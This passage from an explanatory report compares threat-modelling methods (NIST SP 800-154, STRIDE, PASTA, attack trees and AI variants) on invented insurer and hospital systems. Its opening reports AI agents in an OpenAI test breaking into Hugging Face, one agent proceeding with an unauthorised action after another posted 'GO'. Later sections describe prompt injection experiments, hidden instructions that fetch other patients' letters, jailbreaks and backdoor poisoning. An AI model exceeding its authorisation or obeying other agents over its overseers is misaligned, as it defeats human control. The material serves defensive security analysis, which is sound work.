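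Hugging Face could have described the same break-in using the usual three parts of an attack vector. The source was someone with a leaked login, the content was a set of malicious files and requests, and the processors were Hugging Face's servers. Whether the intruder was a person or an AI system hardly matters for that analysis, except that 1,200 agents can try many more things in a day than a person can.

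Information-flow control would have had trouble with this case too. FIDES assumes that the model and the user's instructions are trustworthy, but here the harmful plans grew out of a task that OpenAI itself had set. Labels might have helped at one point, when an agent hesitated over an unauthorised action and went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A rule against acting on untrusted messages would have blocked that step, but only if the software was labelling the channel the messages passed through. OpenAI instead relies partly on monitoring the models' written reasoning. It says its current monitors, which were not running on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

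An analyst can still record this kind of threat by entering the agent as a source in step 2, with ordinary requests as the content and every service it can reach as a processor. In the invented hospital, the assistant might fetch another patient's letters because they made its draft more complete. Multifactor authentication would not stop this, since the assistant is already logged in, but the per-patient check would refuse the request whether it originated with an attacker or with the model.

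## How process-based methods work: STRIDE, PASTA and attack trees

To find harm that exposes no protected data, such as a flood of needless appointments, an analyst can start from what the system does. STRIDE, the best-known method of this kind, grew out of an internal Microsoft document that Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder wrote in 1999. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat.

Suppose, for example, that an invented company sells insurers access to a model that estimates repair costs. An insurer's software sends a photograph of a crashed car and an access key over the internet, and the model returns an estimate. Like *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), the table pairs each threat with the property it violates. It also adds a question for the company.

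| Threat | Property lost | Question for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Could someone pretend to be one of the insurers? |
| Tampering | Integrity | Could someone change the model or an estimate? |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Could an insurer deny having sent 40,000 photographs that appear on its bill? |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Could one insurer see another's photographs? |
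| Denial of service | Availability | Could someone send so many photographs that the model stops answering? |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Could an insurer's account gain an engineer's powers? |

Three of STRIDE's properties, confidentiality, integrity and availability, are also the NIST draft's three security objectives, though in STRIDE availability covers the service as well as the data. The other three concern who is acting and what that person may do.

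### Drawing the system

The analyst begins with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: processes (running code), data stores (data at rest), external entities (people or systems outside the team's control) and data flows, which carry data between the others. The analyst then adds trust boundaries. Adam Shostack, who was in charge of threat modelling methods at Microsoft, describes these as places where the two sides operate at different privilege levels (Shostack, 2008, *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*). One separates the insurers' software, which may only request estimates, from the company's own servers. Some learners got stuck on what "trust" meant, so Shostack is shortening the term to "boundary" in the new edition of his textbook (Shostack + Friends, *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*).

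Programmers are used to thinking about the order in which code runs, and many draw that instead of the flow of data. According to Microsoft's *threat modeling once again*, this is the most common beginner's mistake, because threats arrive through data.

The company's first sketch might show an insurer's software, a program that runs the model, the weights file that the program reads, and a log of requests. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, gives some rules for checking a sketch like this. Every data store needs a reader and a writer, and a process has to carry data between a person and a store. The company's sketch breaks the first rule because it shows nothing writing the weights or reading the log. Engineers do both through an administration tool, so the corrected diagram includes the engineers and the tool.

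```
               :                                          :
               :        +--3--=weights=<----6---+         :
               :        v                       |         :
[customer]--1--:--> (serving program)     (admin tool)<---:--5--[engineer]
          <-2--:---     |                       ^     ----:--8->
               :        +--4-->=request log=-7--+         :
```

Square brackets mark external entities, round brackets mark processes, equals signs mark data stores, and dotted vertical lines mark trust boundaries. The customer is an insurer's software. Flow 1 carries a photograph and an access key, and flow 2 returns the estimate. Flow 3 loads the weights into the serving program, and flow 4 records each request. An engineer sends commands and new weights through flow 5, and the tool saves the weights through flow 6. Flows 7 and 8 bring log entries to the engineer's screen.

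Without the correction, the analyst could easily have overlooked a thief with an engineer's password, because the first sketch showed no route from an engineer to the weights.

### Asking the six questions

Some threats make little sense for some elements. For example, a file has no privileges to raise, and only someone who takes an action can deny having taken it. Microsoft's standard table shows which threats to consider for each kind of element.

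| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data flow | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Data store | – | Yes | Logs only | Yes | Yes | – |

Logs are an exception among data stores because someone who deletes log entries can then deny what the entries recorded. Shostack does not claim that the table suits everyone, since it reflects the kinds of flaws for which Microsoft issues updates. *Final Architecture Specification of security, privacy, and incentive mechanisms* (2009) finds the table unsuitable for its design and assigns repudiation to data flows instead of external entities and processes.

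In the per-element form of STRIDE, the analyst takes one element at a time and asks the questions in its row. For the weights file, the analyst asks whether someone could alter it, copy it or make it unavailable. For the serving program, spoofing might be a fake server that collects insurers' access keys, and elevation of privilege might be an image file that makes the program run the sender's code.

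The company's diagram has two external entities, two processes, two data stores (one of them a log) and eight flows. The number of questions is therefore

(2 × 2) + (2 × 6) + 3 + 4 + (8 × 3) = 47

Shostack says a typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements, and this one has only 14. Many of the answers will be trivial. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* uses an even smaller diagram that produces at least 18 threats, most of them not meaningful.

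A team short of time can examine only the elements that touch a trust boundary, which Shostack (2008) gave as the minimum in a conference talk. In the example, these are the two external entities, the two processes and flows 1, 2, 5 and 8, which together account for 28 questions. But the 19 questions left out include whether someone could copy the weights file, probably the company's most valuable possession. The analyst might still find that threat by asking what an intruder could do with the administration tool.

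The per-interaction form treats an origin, a flow and a destination as one unit. For flow 2, the analyst considers the serving program, the estimate and the insurer together, and might ask whether the estimate could go to the wrong insurer. These questions are more specific, but the table is larger. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) quotes a description of this form as "too complex to use without a reference chart handy". However, the student teams in the experiment did about equally well with either form.

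Neither form is good at finding threats that involve a long chain of components. Hernan and colleagues admit that parts that are each safe from spoofing may not be safe once connected. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites the same limitation from a test on power-grid monitoring equipment. If the invented company later retrained its model on logged photographs, an insurer could influence the model through flows 1, 4 and 7, each of which might look harmless by itself.

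After listing the threats, the team decides how to handle each one. Shostack prefers, in order, redesigning the system to remove the threat, using a standard control, inventing a new control, and accepting the risk. The company could stop storing photographs in the log, which is better than encrypting them because it removes the threat that they will leak from there. Finally, the team checks that the diagram matches the finished software.

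STRIDE doesn't rank threats. For a time, Microsoft teams scored risks with DREAD, but Shostack criticised it for adding numbers without defining their scales. Multiplying ratings of low, medium and high has much the same problem. STRIDE also finds design flaws more readily than programming errors. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) explains that this is because teams usually draw the diagram before most of the code exists.

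### Attack trees

To build an attack tree, the analyst writes an attacker's goal at the top and divides it into smaller goals until each one is a single action. The attacker needs to complete only one of the branches under an OR node, but all of the branches under an AND node.

STRIDE can supply the goals for attack trees. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) provides a set of trees arranged by STRIDE threat and element type, each with a successful threat at the top. For the invented company, the threat of information disclosure from the weights file suggests copying the model as a goal. The attacker's costs below are also invented.

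- Get a working copy of the model (OR): $15,000
  - Steal the weights (AND): $15,000
    - Get an engineer's access (OR): $5,000
      - Trick an engineer into revealing a password: $5,000
      - Bribe an engineer: $60,000
    - Copy the file out without setting off an alarm: $10,000
  - Train an imitation on the model's answers (AND): $17,000
    - Collect 200,000 photographs of crashed cars: $8,000
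    - Get an estimate for each photograph (OR): $3,000
      - Pay as a customer, at 10 cents each: $20,000
      - Use access keys stolen from insurers: $3,000
    - Train the imitation: $6,000

The analyst fills in the single actions first and works upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches:

stealing the weights = min(5,000, 60,000) + 10,000 = $15,000

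training an imitation = 8,000 + min(20,000, 3,000) + 6,000 = $17,000

The cheapest path to a copy is therefore to trick an engineer and take the file.

Suppose the company gives its engineers physical security keys, which raise the cost of tricking an engineer from $5,000 to $50,000. It could also set a daily limit on each insurer's access key, so that stolen access keys are no longer enough to collect 200,000 estimates. The next table shows the recalculated tree.

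| Controls | Stealing the weights | Training an imitation | Cheapest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $15,000 | $17,000 | $15,000 |
| Security keys | $60,000 | $17,000 | $17,000 |
| Daily limit | $15,000 | $34,000 | $15,000 |
| Both | $60,000 | $34,000 | $34,000 |

The security keys alone add $2,000 to the attacker's cost and the daily limit alone adds nothing, but together they add $19,000. A method that scores each control separately and adds up the results can't show this. The hospital's two training controls, by contrast, were each worth less once the other was in place.

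The calculation assumes that attackers know the costs and choose the cheapest path, but a rival company might pay more to avoid committing a burglary. The copies may also differ in quality, since an imitation is usually worse than the original. Analysts can put probabilities on the tree instead of costs. For independent actions, analysts multiply the probabilities at an AND node and use the formula for two independent controls at an OR node.

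An attack tree's usefulness depends on the choice of goal. Stefan Beyer, of the security firm Oak Security, describes attack trees as a tool for depth, not discovery (Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*). For example, studying the tree above would not reveal the threat of a flood of requests.

### PASTA and VAST

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, uses both data flow diagrams and attack trees in a longer procedure that starts with business objectives and ends with business impact. Its seven stages are listed below, with typical inputs and outputs for a company like this one.

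| Stage | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define business objectives | Contracts, legal duties, managers' priorities | A statement of what the business can't afford to lose, such as its lead over rival models |
| 2. Define the technical scope | Network plans, lists of software and suppliers | A list of the parts to examine |
| 3. Decompose the application | That list, descriptions of how people use the system | A data flow diagram with trust boundaries |
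| 4. Analyse threats | The diagram, reports of recent attacks | Likely attackers, with their aims and methods |
| 5. Analyse vulnerabilities and weaknesses | The threats, test results, lists of known flaws | Flaws matched to the threats that could exploit them |
| 6. Model attacks | The threats and matching flaws | Attack trees showing which paths could work |
| 7. Analyse risk and impact | The attack paths, the business objectives | Estimated losses, recommended controls, remaining risk |

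Suppose the invented company finds in stage 1 that contracts worth $400,000 a year depend on its model being better than its rivals'. In stage 4, it identifies a rival developer as a likely attacker. In stage 5, it tests its access keys and finds that they have no daily limit, and in stage 6 it builds the attack tree. In stage 7, it compares the attacker's cost with what a copy is worth to the rival. Raising the cost from $15,000 to $34,000 may stop a small thief but not a competitor who hopes to win those contracts, so the company might also pay for monitoring that looks for many new accounts sending similar photographs.

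"Simulation" can mean working through an attack on paper or having a tester try it. Trying the attack gives better evidence about whether a path works but takes longer. Beyer credits PASTA with linking technical threats to business impact but criticizes how much work and expertise it requires. He is promoting a competing method, but the table supports him on the amount of work, since a small team could complete a STRIDE analysis before it reached PASTA's stage 4.

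VAST (Visual, Agile and Simple Threat modelling) is the method behind the commercial tool ThreatModeler. It uses separate models for applications and for the infrastructure that runs them. The application models are process-flow diagrams, which follow a user's steps through the software. For the invented company, the steps might be signing up, receiving a free trial, uploading photographs and reading estimates. Seeing the steps in order makes some misuse easier to spot, such as one person signing up for fifty trials to train an imitation model.

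### Adapting the six questions to machine learning

Machine learning complicates the STRIDE questions because an attacker can change a model's behaviour without changing its code. Microsoft's 2019 guidance for machine learning systems keeps the usual procedure but moves the trust boundary. It advises teams to assume that their training data has been poisoned and that the data's supplier may be compromised, then plan how they would notice and recover. The guidance also lists attacks specific to machine learning. It is advice from practitioners and doesn't include an experiment measuring how many more threats a team finds by following it.

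Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani published STRIDE-AI in 2021 and developed it further in 2022. It adds to STRIDE a way to link machine learning failures to threats. The analyst first lists the assets at each stage of a model's life, such as raw data, labels and the trained model. For each asset, the analyst asks how it could fail, which security property the failure would violate, and which of the six STRIDE threats could cause it. If the labels in a training set are wrong, for example, their integrity is lost and tampering is a possible cause. Mauri and Damiani illustrated the method with a case from a European research project, which shows that people can follow the steps but not that they find more threats than with ordinary STRIDE.

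A separate framework with the same name, *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), redefines each of the six threats for AI systems.

| Original threat | 2026 version | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers free access to a well-known model and records users' code |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | Someone adds backdoor triggers to the training data |
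| Repudiation | Provenance loss | Nobody can trace a harmful output because someone switched off the logs |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated questions to a medical model reveal patients' data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially made inputs use as much computing power as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A jailbreak gets a model to write forbidden content |

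The analyst marks "probabilistic trust boundaries", a term that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't define, on the data flow diagram and looks for the new threats at each one. The analyst then produces attack trees and a risk score. The new meanings are useful in addition to the old ones, but they shouldn't replace them. An outsider with an insurer's stolen access key is spoofing a customer, not a model, so a team that used only the new table could miss the attack.

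Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the framework on a chatbot that read customers' e-mails in a test environment. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. They then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put e-mail text between markers to show that it was data, which reduced the rate to 15%. Indirect prompt injection was already well known, so this result shows the effect of the two fixes but doesn't show that the framework was needed to find the threat. The 15% may also be too low, because Nasr and colleagues broke a similar marking defence with attacks adapted to it.

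Zhang and colleagues give the fullest worked example, applying STRIDE to a program that detects pedestrians in camera images, for uses such as self-driving cars. They listed the program's assets, including images, pretrained models and algorithms, and then drew a diagram with 16 elements. They rated all six threats for every element, including the combinations that Microsoft's table leaves out. Of the 96 likelihood ratings, six were high, and five of those were for the external source of images or the flow that brings data into the system.

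Their case adds suppliers of data and pretrained models as external entities that an attacker can spoof. It also shows that machine learning attacks are hard to classify. Poisoned images appear under both spoofing and tampering. The text describes a high risk from images designed to fool the finished detector, yet the only high rating for that part of the system is under denial of service. Hernan and colleagues advise readers not to worry much about such labels, which is reasonable if the team records the threat somewhere. But a team that sorts its work by category might prioritise the wrong threat. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the detector and measured how defences affected its performance, but those results are evidence about the defences, not about STRIDE's ability to find threats.

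*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It includes prompt injection, false material in an agent's memory, unsafe use of tools, and interference with the model's reasoning. Teams can use the category as a reminder to look for these attacks, but it doesn't fit well with the other six, because A describes how an attack happens and each of the others corresponds to the loss of a security property. EchoLeak, for instance, would belong both under A, because it used prompt injection, and under information disclosure, because it revealed company data.

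ASTRIDE is also software that reads diagrams and suggests threats. Bandara and colleagues trained its models on about 1,200 artificial records and show examples in which the models found more threats after training. They call the results accurate but report no accuracy figures. Their training measurements also showed signs of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples better than new ones.

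MAESTRO, which Ken Huang proposed through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model and its data up to the marketplace where agents interact. The analyst looks for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross layers. The search across layers addresses STRIDE's weakness with long chains of components. In the hospital's V5, for example, a document in the data layer causes an action in the layer that runs the agent. Huang supported the proposal with example scenarios, not a measured comparison.

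### Where the two kinds of method overlap

STRIDE diagrams show data stores and data flows, so a STRIDE analyst has to ask where data is held and how it moves. Microsoft chose these diagrams partly because, in Shostack's words, they are "very data-centric". Mauri and Damiani go further by starting with a list of assets, as the NIST draft starts with chosen data. In PASTA's first stage, a team must also decide what matters before it draws anything.

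*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes another mixed method, called eSTRIDE. The analyst studies the assets while drawing the diagram, adds the results to it and then concentrates on the critical parts. Because this happens before the search for threats, the analyst does no separate ranking afterwards. SAFECode's *Tactical Threat Modeling* (2017), a guide from an industry group, allows data flow diagrams, attack trees and lists of security objectives, and suggests that most threat models will combine several formats.

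The starting point still affects what an analyst notices. In the invented company's diagram, the weights are one data store among 14 elements, and the obvious disclosure threat is that somebody copies the model. An analyst who started with the insurers' photographs would ask whether any were in the training set, and whether someone could recover a driver's face or number plate from the weights.

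## Data-centric and process-based methods compared

Two analysts can list different threats for the same system if one starts from the data and the other from a diagram. The table compares the draft SP 800-154 with three process-based methods.

| | SP 800-154 | STRIDE | PASTA | Attack trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Chosen data and a security objective | A data flow diagram | Business objectives | An attacker's goal |
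| Output | Scores for controls against a few attack vectors | A list of threats to each part of the system | Attack paths, estimated losses, recommended controls | Routes to the goal, with costs if wanted |
| Expertise | People who know where the data goes, and someone who knows the attacks on it | People who know the software | Managers, architects and testers | Someone who knows the attack in detail |
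| Effort | Grows with the number of places that hold the data | Grows with the diagram | The most of the four | Small for each goal |
| Coverage | Every form of the chosen data, and little else | Every element in the diagram, but few long chains | One application, from contracts to flaws in the code | One goal |
| Link to business impact | Through the choice of data | None until someone ranks the threats | Direct | Through the choice of goal |

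These entries are judgements, as are the ratings in Beyer's comparison of nine methods. He gives PASTA full marks for ranking risks and STRIDE none. He doesn't rate SP 800-154 because he considers it a frame of reference, not a competing method. His own method, TRACE, gets full marks in every rated category, so his comparison is more useful as a list of what the older methods leave out than as a guide to which is best.

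### STRIDE on the invented hospital

A STRIDE analyst at the invented hospital would first draw a diagram of the assistant. The diagram summarised below shows the assistant before the managers asked to add appointments and e-mail. "Build program" means the software that cleans the letters, trains the model and fills the index.

| Kind of element | In the diagram | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| External entities | The record system, engineers, doctors, support staff | 4 × 2 = 8 |
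| Processes | The build program, the assistant, the search service, the log viewer | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Data stores | The export store, the weights and checkpoints, the index, the logs | (3 × 3) + 4 = 13 |
| Data flows | 18, such as a doctor's request and the draft that comes back | 18 × 3 = 54 |

That makes 99 questions, many with trivial answers. The next table compares the threats an analyst would probably keep with the data-centric list.

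| Threat | Data-centric list | STRIDE list |
|---|---|---|
| V1: a thief with an engineer's password downloads the letters | Yes | Yes, as spoofing and information disclosure |
| V2: a user's queries make the model repeat letters | Yes | Probably not |
| V3: someone copies a checkpoint | Yes | Yes, but perhaps only as theft of a model |
| V4: a support worker reads letters in the logs | Yes | Only in part |
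| V5: a hidden instruction fetches another patient's letter | Yes | Only in part |
| Someone changes a dose in a draft | Not while confidentiality comes first | Yes, as tampering |
| The drafting service stops working | No | Yes, as denial of service |
| A doctor denies having approved a letter | No | Yes, as repudiation |

V2 is hard to see in the diagram. Arrows run from the build program to the weights, from the weights to the assistant, and from the assistant to the doctor. For the last arrow, the analyst asks whether somebody could read, change or block the draft on its way. That question doesn't cover the possibility that the draft itself contains a stranger's letter. An analyst who already knows about memorisation could add the threat, and the "model inversion" entry in the 2026 STRIDE-AI table would prompt an analyst to consider it.

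The logs do appear in the diagram, so the analyst asks whether someone could read them without permission. If only support staff have access, the analyst may consider the question settled and overlook the support worker in V4, who is one of those staff. Beyer sees this as a general weakness of STRIDE, which gives analysts little help with people who misuse legitimate access. The data-centric analyst listed everyone who can read the letters, including support staff.

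For V5, a STRIDE analyst might notice that the search service would return any patient's letter in response to any request. That finding is enough to justify the per-patient check (C4), even if the analyst never thinks of a hidden instruction.

The drafting service and the disputed approval are outside the data-centric model because neither involves a leaked letter. Suppose a patient receives a letter with a wrong dose, and the doctor says she approved a different text. Log deletion (C5) would make this dispute harder to settle, because the hospital would have destroyed its copy of the draft after thirty days. The hospital could keep a hash of each approved draft with the doctor's digital signature. Anyone could then check whether a disputed letter matches the approved version, and the hospital wouldn't have to store the text in its logs.

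The altered dose is a different case, because it is missing from the data-centric list only as a result of the hospital putting confidentiality first. It would appear if the hospital chose integrity. The comparison is only an illustration, since anyone who has already written V1 to V5 will look for them in the diagram.

### The argument over assets

Practitioners have argued for years about whether threat modelling should start from assets. Shostack advised against it in his textbook. The consultant Gunnar Peterson replied in a review that starting from software suits a software company but works less well for a bank, a supply chain or a healthcare company. In those organisations, he wrote, discussing accounts, confidential data and supplier access involves more people and makes it easier to connect threats to business impact.

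Shostack writes in *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?* that "there's no direct line from assets to threats", so someone with a list of assets still needs a method for finding threats. He gives the example of a retail bank, whose main asset is money. Money moves between accounts only in the general ledger, but nearly every system at the bank can reach the ledger, including the web pages that show balances, the card systems and the programs that calculate tax. Even systems that should only read the ledger can often move money. An analyst who starts from the ledger and lists everything with access to it ends up with a model of the bank's software. This takes more work than modelling the software directly, because other people have to explain the business processes.

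The two men disagree less than this suggests. Shostack accepts that assets help to link threats to business impact, though in his experience they come up after a team has found a problem in the software. He concludes that the right starting point depends on the analyst. People who build or run software should start with the software because they know it best. A consultant to senior managers may have to start with the assets, since the managers don't know how their systems fit together.

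Shostack's first point holds for machine learning. Examining a discharge letter doesn't suggest membership inference or the recovery of text from embeddings. The hospital's analyst found those attacks in public lists because step 2 of the NIST draft is to identify attack vectors, but the draft gives no procedure for thinking of them.

His bank example applies less well because the hospital's letters are in six locations and most of the hospital's other software never touches them. Starting from the letters therefore reduced the work, unlike starting from the ledger. A company that fed its customer records into every product would be in the bank's position.

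The other reason is that a conventional program's rules are in its code, but a machine learning model's rules come from its data, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues emphasise. A complete diagram of the bank's software can show every route by which money moves. The hospital's diagram would show a file of weights, but neither it nor the training code would reveal that the file contains part of somebody's letter. Tracing the letters adds information that the software model lacks. A software-first analyst can fill the gap by asking what each process's output retains of its input.

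Peterson's claim about involving more people also fits the hospital. A pharmacist has to check old letters for withdrawn drug guidance, and a data steward may know about copies that the security team has never seen. Neither would necessarily attend a meeting about a software diagram. Involving more people takes time, though. Beyer says that OCTAVE Allegro, an established method that starts from an organisation's most important information, engages operational staff but needs many workshops.

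Part of the dispute is about the word "asset". Shostack + Friends Blog's *Assets, Again* says it can mean things you want to protect, things attackers want, or stepping stones to either. It criticises a plan that counted infrastructure, software and protocols as assets, and recommends asking first what the team is working on. SP 800-154 mostly avoids this problem because the analyst has to choose particular data to protect. ENISA's six asset categories, which include tools and people, are more open to the criticism.

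### Intel's case for working from the bottom up

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also argue for starting from assets, but they object to a different alternative, analysing one attack at a time, which they call "top-down". A defender using MITRE ATLAS this way takes an attack, looks for a weakness in the product that would allow each step, then repeats this for the next attack. Every new attack that researchers publish adds work. The method also requires a view of every system involved, which few companies have when they use a supplier's model.

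In the "bottom-up" alternative, the defender studies the product once and records what power each weakness could give an attacker over each type of asset. A separate library lists the minimum powers that each attack needs. Software can then compare the two lists. An attack is in scope if

for every power r that it needs, the product's list has a power c at least as strong as r

The main example is a backdoor in a filter that blocks offensive adverts. The attacker needs to contribute to the training data and put the trigger into an advert. Someone who can contribute data but can't afford advertising space can't use the backdoor.

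In the hypothetical hospital, getting the model to repeat letters (V2) requires being able to write requests and read the answers, which every doctor's account allows. If researchers later publish another attack with the same requirements, the analyst can see immediately that it is in scope.

The division of labour also lets a hardware specialist report that a fault allows brief changes to a model's weights without knowing which AI attacks would exploit it. Two products that use the same supplier's model can share one set of assumptions about the supplier.

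The comparison can still produce false alarms. One attacker may have the first power and an unrelated person the second, so an analyst has to check that one person, or people working together, could have both when they need them. The library of attacks was also unfinished when Intel's researchers described the method. Their argument is also a weak objection to STRIDE, since a STRIDE analyst too studies the system once rather than once for each attack. The researchers recommend combining the two perspectives.

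The method is illustrated with Enterprise RAG, a system that answers employees' questions by retrieving passages from company documents. The analysis divides the system into four zones: the documents, the software that processes and indexes them, the language model with its filters, and monitoring. For each zone, it lists the assets, the powers an attacker might gain and the controls. It concludes that the documents and the index are well protected, but that a cleverly worded request might get past the filters around the model. It recommends concentrating on that weakness instead of adding protection everywhere.

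The case study shows that an analyst can apply the scheme to a realistic design. It doesn't compare the scheme with another method, measure how long the analysis took, or report an attempted attack on the filters. The weakness it identifies is familiar, and an analyst using STRIDE or ATLAS might well have found it. The case study lists a fine-tuning dataset among the system's assets but omits it from the summary of the four zones, so it doesn't test the strongest reason for following data through a pipeline, which is that trained weights can reveal their training data.

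In a second example, an imagined AI agent writes programs in Rust. An attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name as one of the company's private packages. The agent adds the package to a project without specifying its source, and the build tool downloads the attacker's version. The researchers say that an asset-centric analysis reveals the whole attack path while a traditional one would focus on the machine that runs the build, but they don't have anyone try the traditional analysis.

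### Experiments on threat modelling methods

The best measurements cover only STRIDE. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a newspaper's digital publishing system that had no security measures yet. Two of the researchers checked each team's threats using Microsoft's published catalogue.

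They calculated two measures of quality:

precision = correct threats ÷ all threats the team listed

recall = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + overlooked threats)

Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36, so most of the threats the teams reported were correct, but they missed nearly two thirds of the total. They found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 counting the time spent writing them up. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and they didn't seem to realise how much they had missed.

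The teams' results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its part of the system, and another found 8 of 60. Spending more time didn't reliably help. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and permission controls. They drew much larger diagrams and did somewhat worse, with 0.5 threats per hour, a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

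These students were new to the method, and professionals might do better. The recall figure is also limited because Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it matched Microsoft's catalogue. Threats outside the catalogue therefore had no effect on a team's recall, whether or not the team noticed them. If the same test and catalogue were used for the invented hospital, a team could achieve perfect recall without considering memorised letters.

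The third-year teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand they concentrated on information, such as a news story, and paid much less attention to services. None considered who could delete information. Afterwards they covered services too, but they sometimes wrote about data stores instead of the information inside them, which the researchers attribute to the diagrams. The hospital's two lists differ in a similar way. The evidence is weak because there were only four teams and a second look would probably improve any list.

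Tuma and Scandariato compared STRIDE's per-element and per-interaction forms in an experiment that Mbaka and Tuma later repeated with 45 students and a home monitoring system. The original experiment found a significant difference only in recall. The repeat measured precision and productivity and, like the original, found no significant difference in either. A separate statistical test couldn't show that the two forms were equivalent, so whether they differ remains an open question. Teams using the per-interaction form did slightly better, which is some evidence against its reputation as a form for experts.

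*Finding Security Threats That Matter*, a case study with seven industry professionals, comes closest to testing an asset-based method against a flow-based one. Two teams analysed a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, and a team of four used eSTRIDE, the variant that considers assets first. After three hours of training, each team had six hours for the analysis.

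| Result | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct high-priority threats | 4 | 8 |
| Correct medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 |
| Correct low-priority threats | 6 | 4 |
| Threats with too little detail to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more. It also worked out how each attack would happen, while the STRIDE team left entries such as "The phone can be hacked". The STRIDE team finished about an hour early and could have used that time to add detail.

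This result favours thinking about assets early, but it is weak evidence. In the student study, teams using the same method found between 8 and 53 correct threats, so a difference between 4 and 8 could easily come from differences between the teams' members. The eSTRIDE team also had an extra member, although that person was a trainee. eSTRIDE still begins with a data flow diagram, so the comparison is between two ways of using a diagram, not between data-first and diagram-first analysis.

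Results in this field don't always replicate. Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment in which people found threats better with a visual risk assessment method than with a textual one. When researchers repeated it with students, the two methods were statistically equivalent. Scandariato and colleagues report another comparison, in which 63 students seemed to find more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases (descriptions of how someone could abuse a system's functions), but nobody checked whether the threats were correct. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024), a plan for a new experiment, earlier studies also hadn't examined how to help people decide whether a suggested threat is real.

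None of these experiments tests SP 800-154. The three studies of STRIDE used a publishing system, a home monitor and a vehicle app, so they don't show which method works best on a machine learning pipeline. The AI versions of STRIDE from 2025 and 2026 don't show this either, because their developers demonstrated them on examples and didn't have a second team use another method for comparison.

### What NIST did with genomic data

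NIST's later work combines the two approaches. For example, its genomic data project applied STRIDE to one kind of sensitive data. The cybersecurity volume of the project's draft guide is a separate draft, CSWP 35, on the work of a DNA sequencing laboratory.

According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling the Genomic Data Sequencing Workflow (Threat Model Thursday)*, CSWP 35 follows the Four Question Framework, the same four questions associated with the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*. It doesn't use the four steps of SP 800-154 as its framework. Its analysts drew data flow diagrams for the STRIDE analysis and also built attack trees. They accounted for the value of the data by marking some connections as "high value dataflows" and ranking attacks on the most valuable assets first.

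The review calls the marked flows a fascinating idea but asks whether they draw attention away from other parts of the system. It praises the draft for explaining that the same outage could be serious for a laboratory that tracks diseases and minor for an agricultural researcher. It also says the draft's length (about 50 pages of content) and depth may be intimidating, and suggests separating the instructions from the example.

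The privacy volume, an initial public draft from August 2025, follows its own sequence, which NIST describes as documenting the architecture, identifying threats, applying sample interventions and repeating the process as needed. SP 800-154 treats privacy as part of confidentiality, so the separate volume suggests that the project's analysts found this too narrow for genomic data. The project shows that a team protecting particular data can reasonably choose to draw the system first, though one project isn't a change of policy, and NIST still plans to finalise SP 800-154.

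### Choosing and combining methods

A team can choose its starting point by asking what the worst harm would be and how many systems handle the data involved.

- Start with the data if the worst harm is that particular data leaks, changes or disappears, and only a few systems hold it.
- Start with a data flow diagram if nearly every system holds the data, or if the worst harm would come from what the system does.
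- Start with PASTA only if managers need estimates of business losses and the organisation has the staff for all seven stages.

Whichever method a machine learning team starts with, it should then make a shorter second pass with the other. In the invented hospital, the data-centric list already covers information disclosure, and the hospital has postponed integrity. A second analyst could therefore skip the STRIDE questions on disclosure and tampering. The remaining 47 of the 99 questions cover the two threats missing from the data-centric list. A team that started with STRIDE would instead trace the contents of its most sensitive data store through every program that reads them, including the training program.

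The second pass works better if different people make it. In the vehicle study, the two teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, with 6 in common, for a total of 19. Some of the gain over either team alone came from the extra people and some perhaps from the different methods, but a team that wants a fuller list benefits either way.

Attack trees are worth drawing afterwards, for the few threats where a control is expensive or several controls work together. The hospital might draw one for the extraction of letters, since V3 and V4 both make V2 easier. The hospital should list the outage and the disputed approval separately from V1 to V5, because a control's score for keeping letters confidential doesn't measure whether doctors can still send patients home when the assistant fails.

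## Checking a threat model, keeping it current and using software to build it

The student teams Scandariato and colleagues observed missed nearly two thirds of the threats in their system and didn't seem to realise it. People who build a threat model are therefore poorly placed to judge how complete it is, so somebody else should review it. At the invented hospital, the reviewer could be an engineer from another department who has a few days to spare and permission to read patients' letters.

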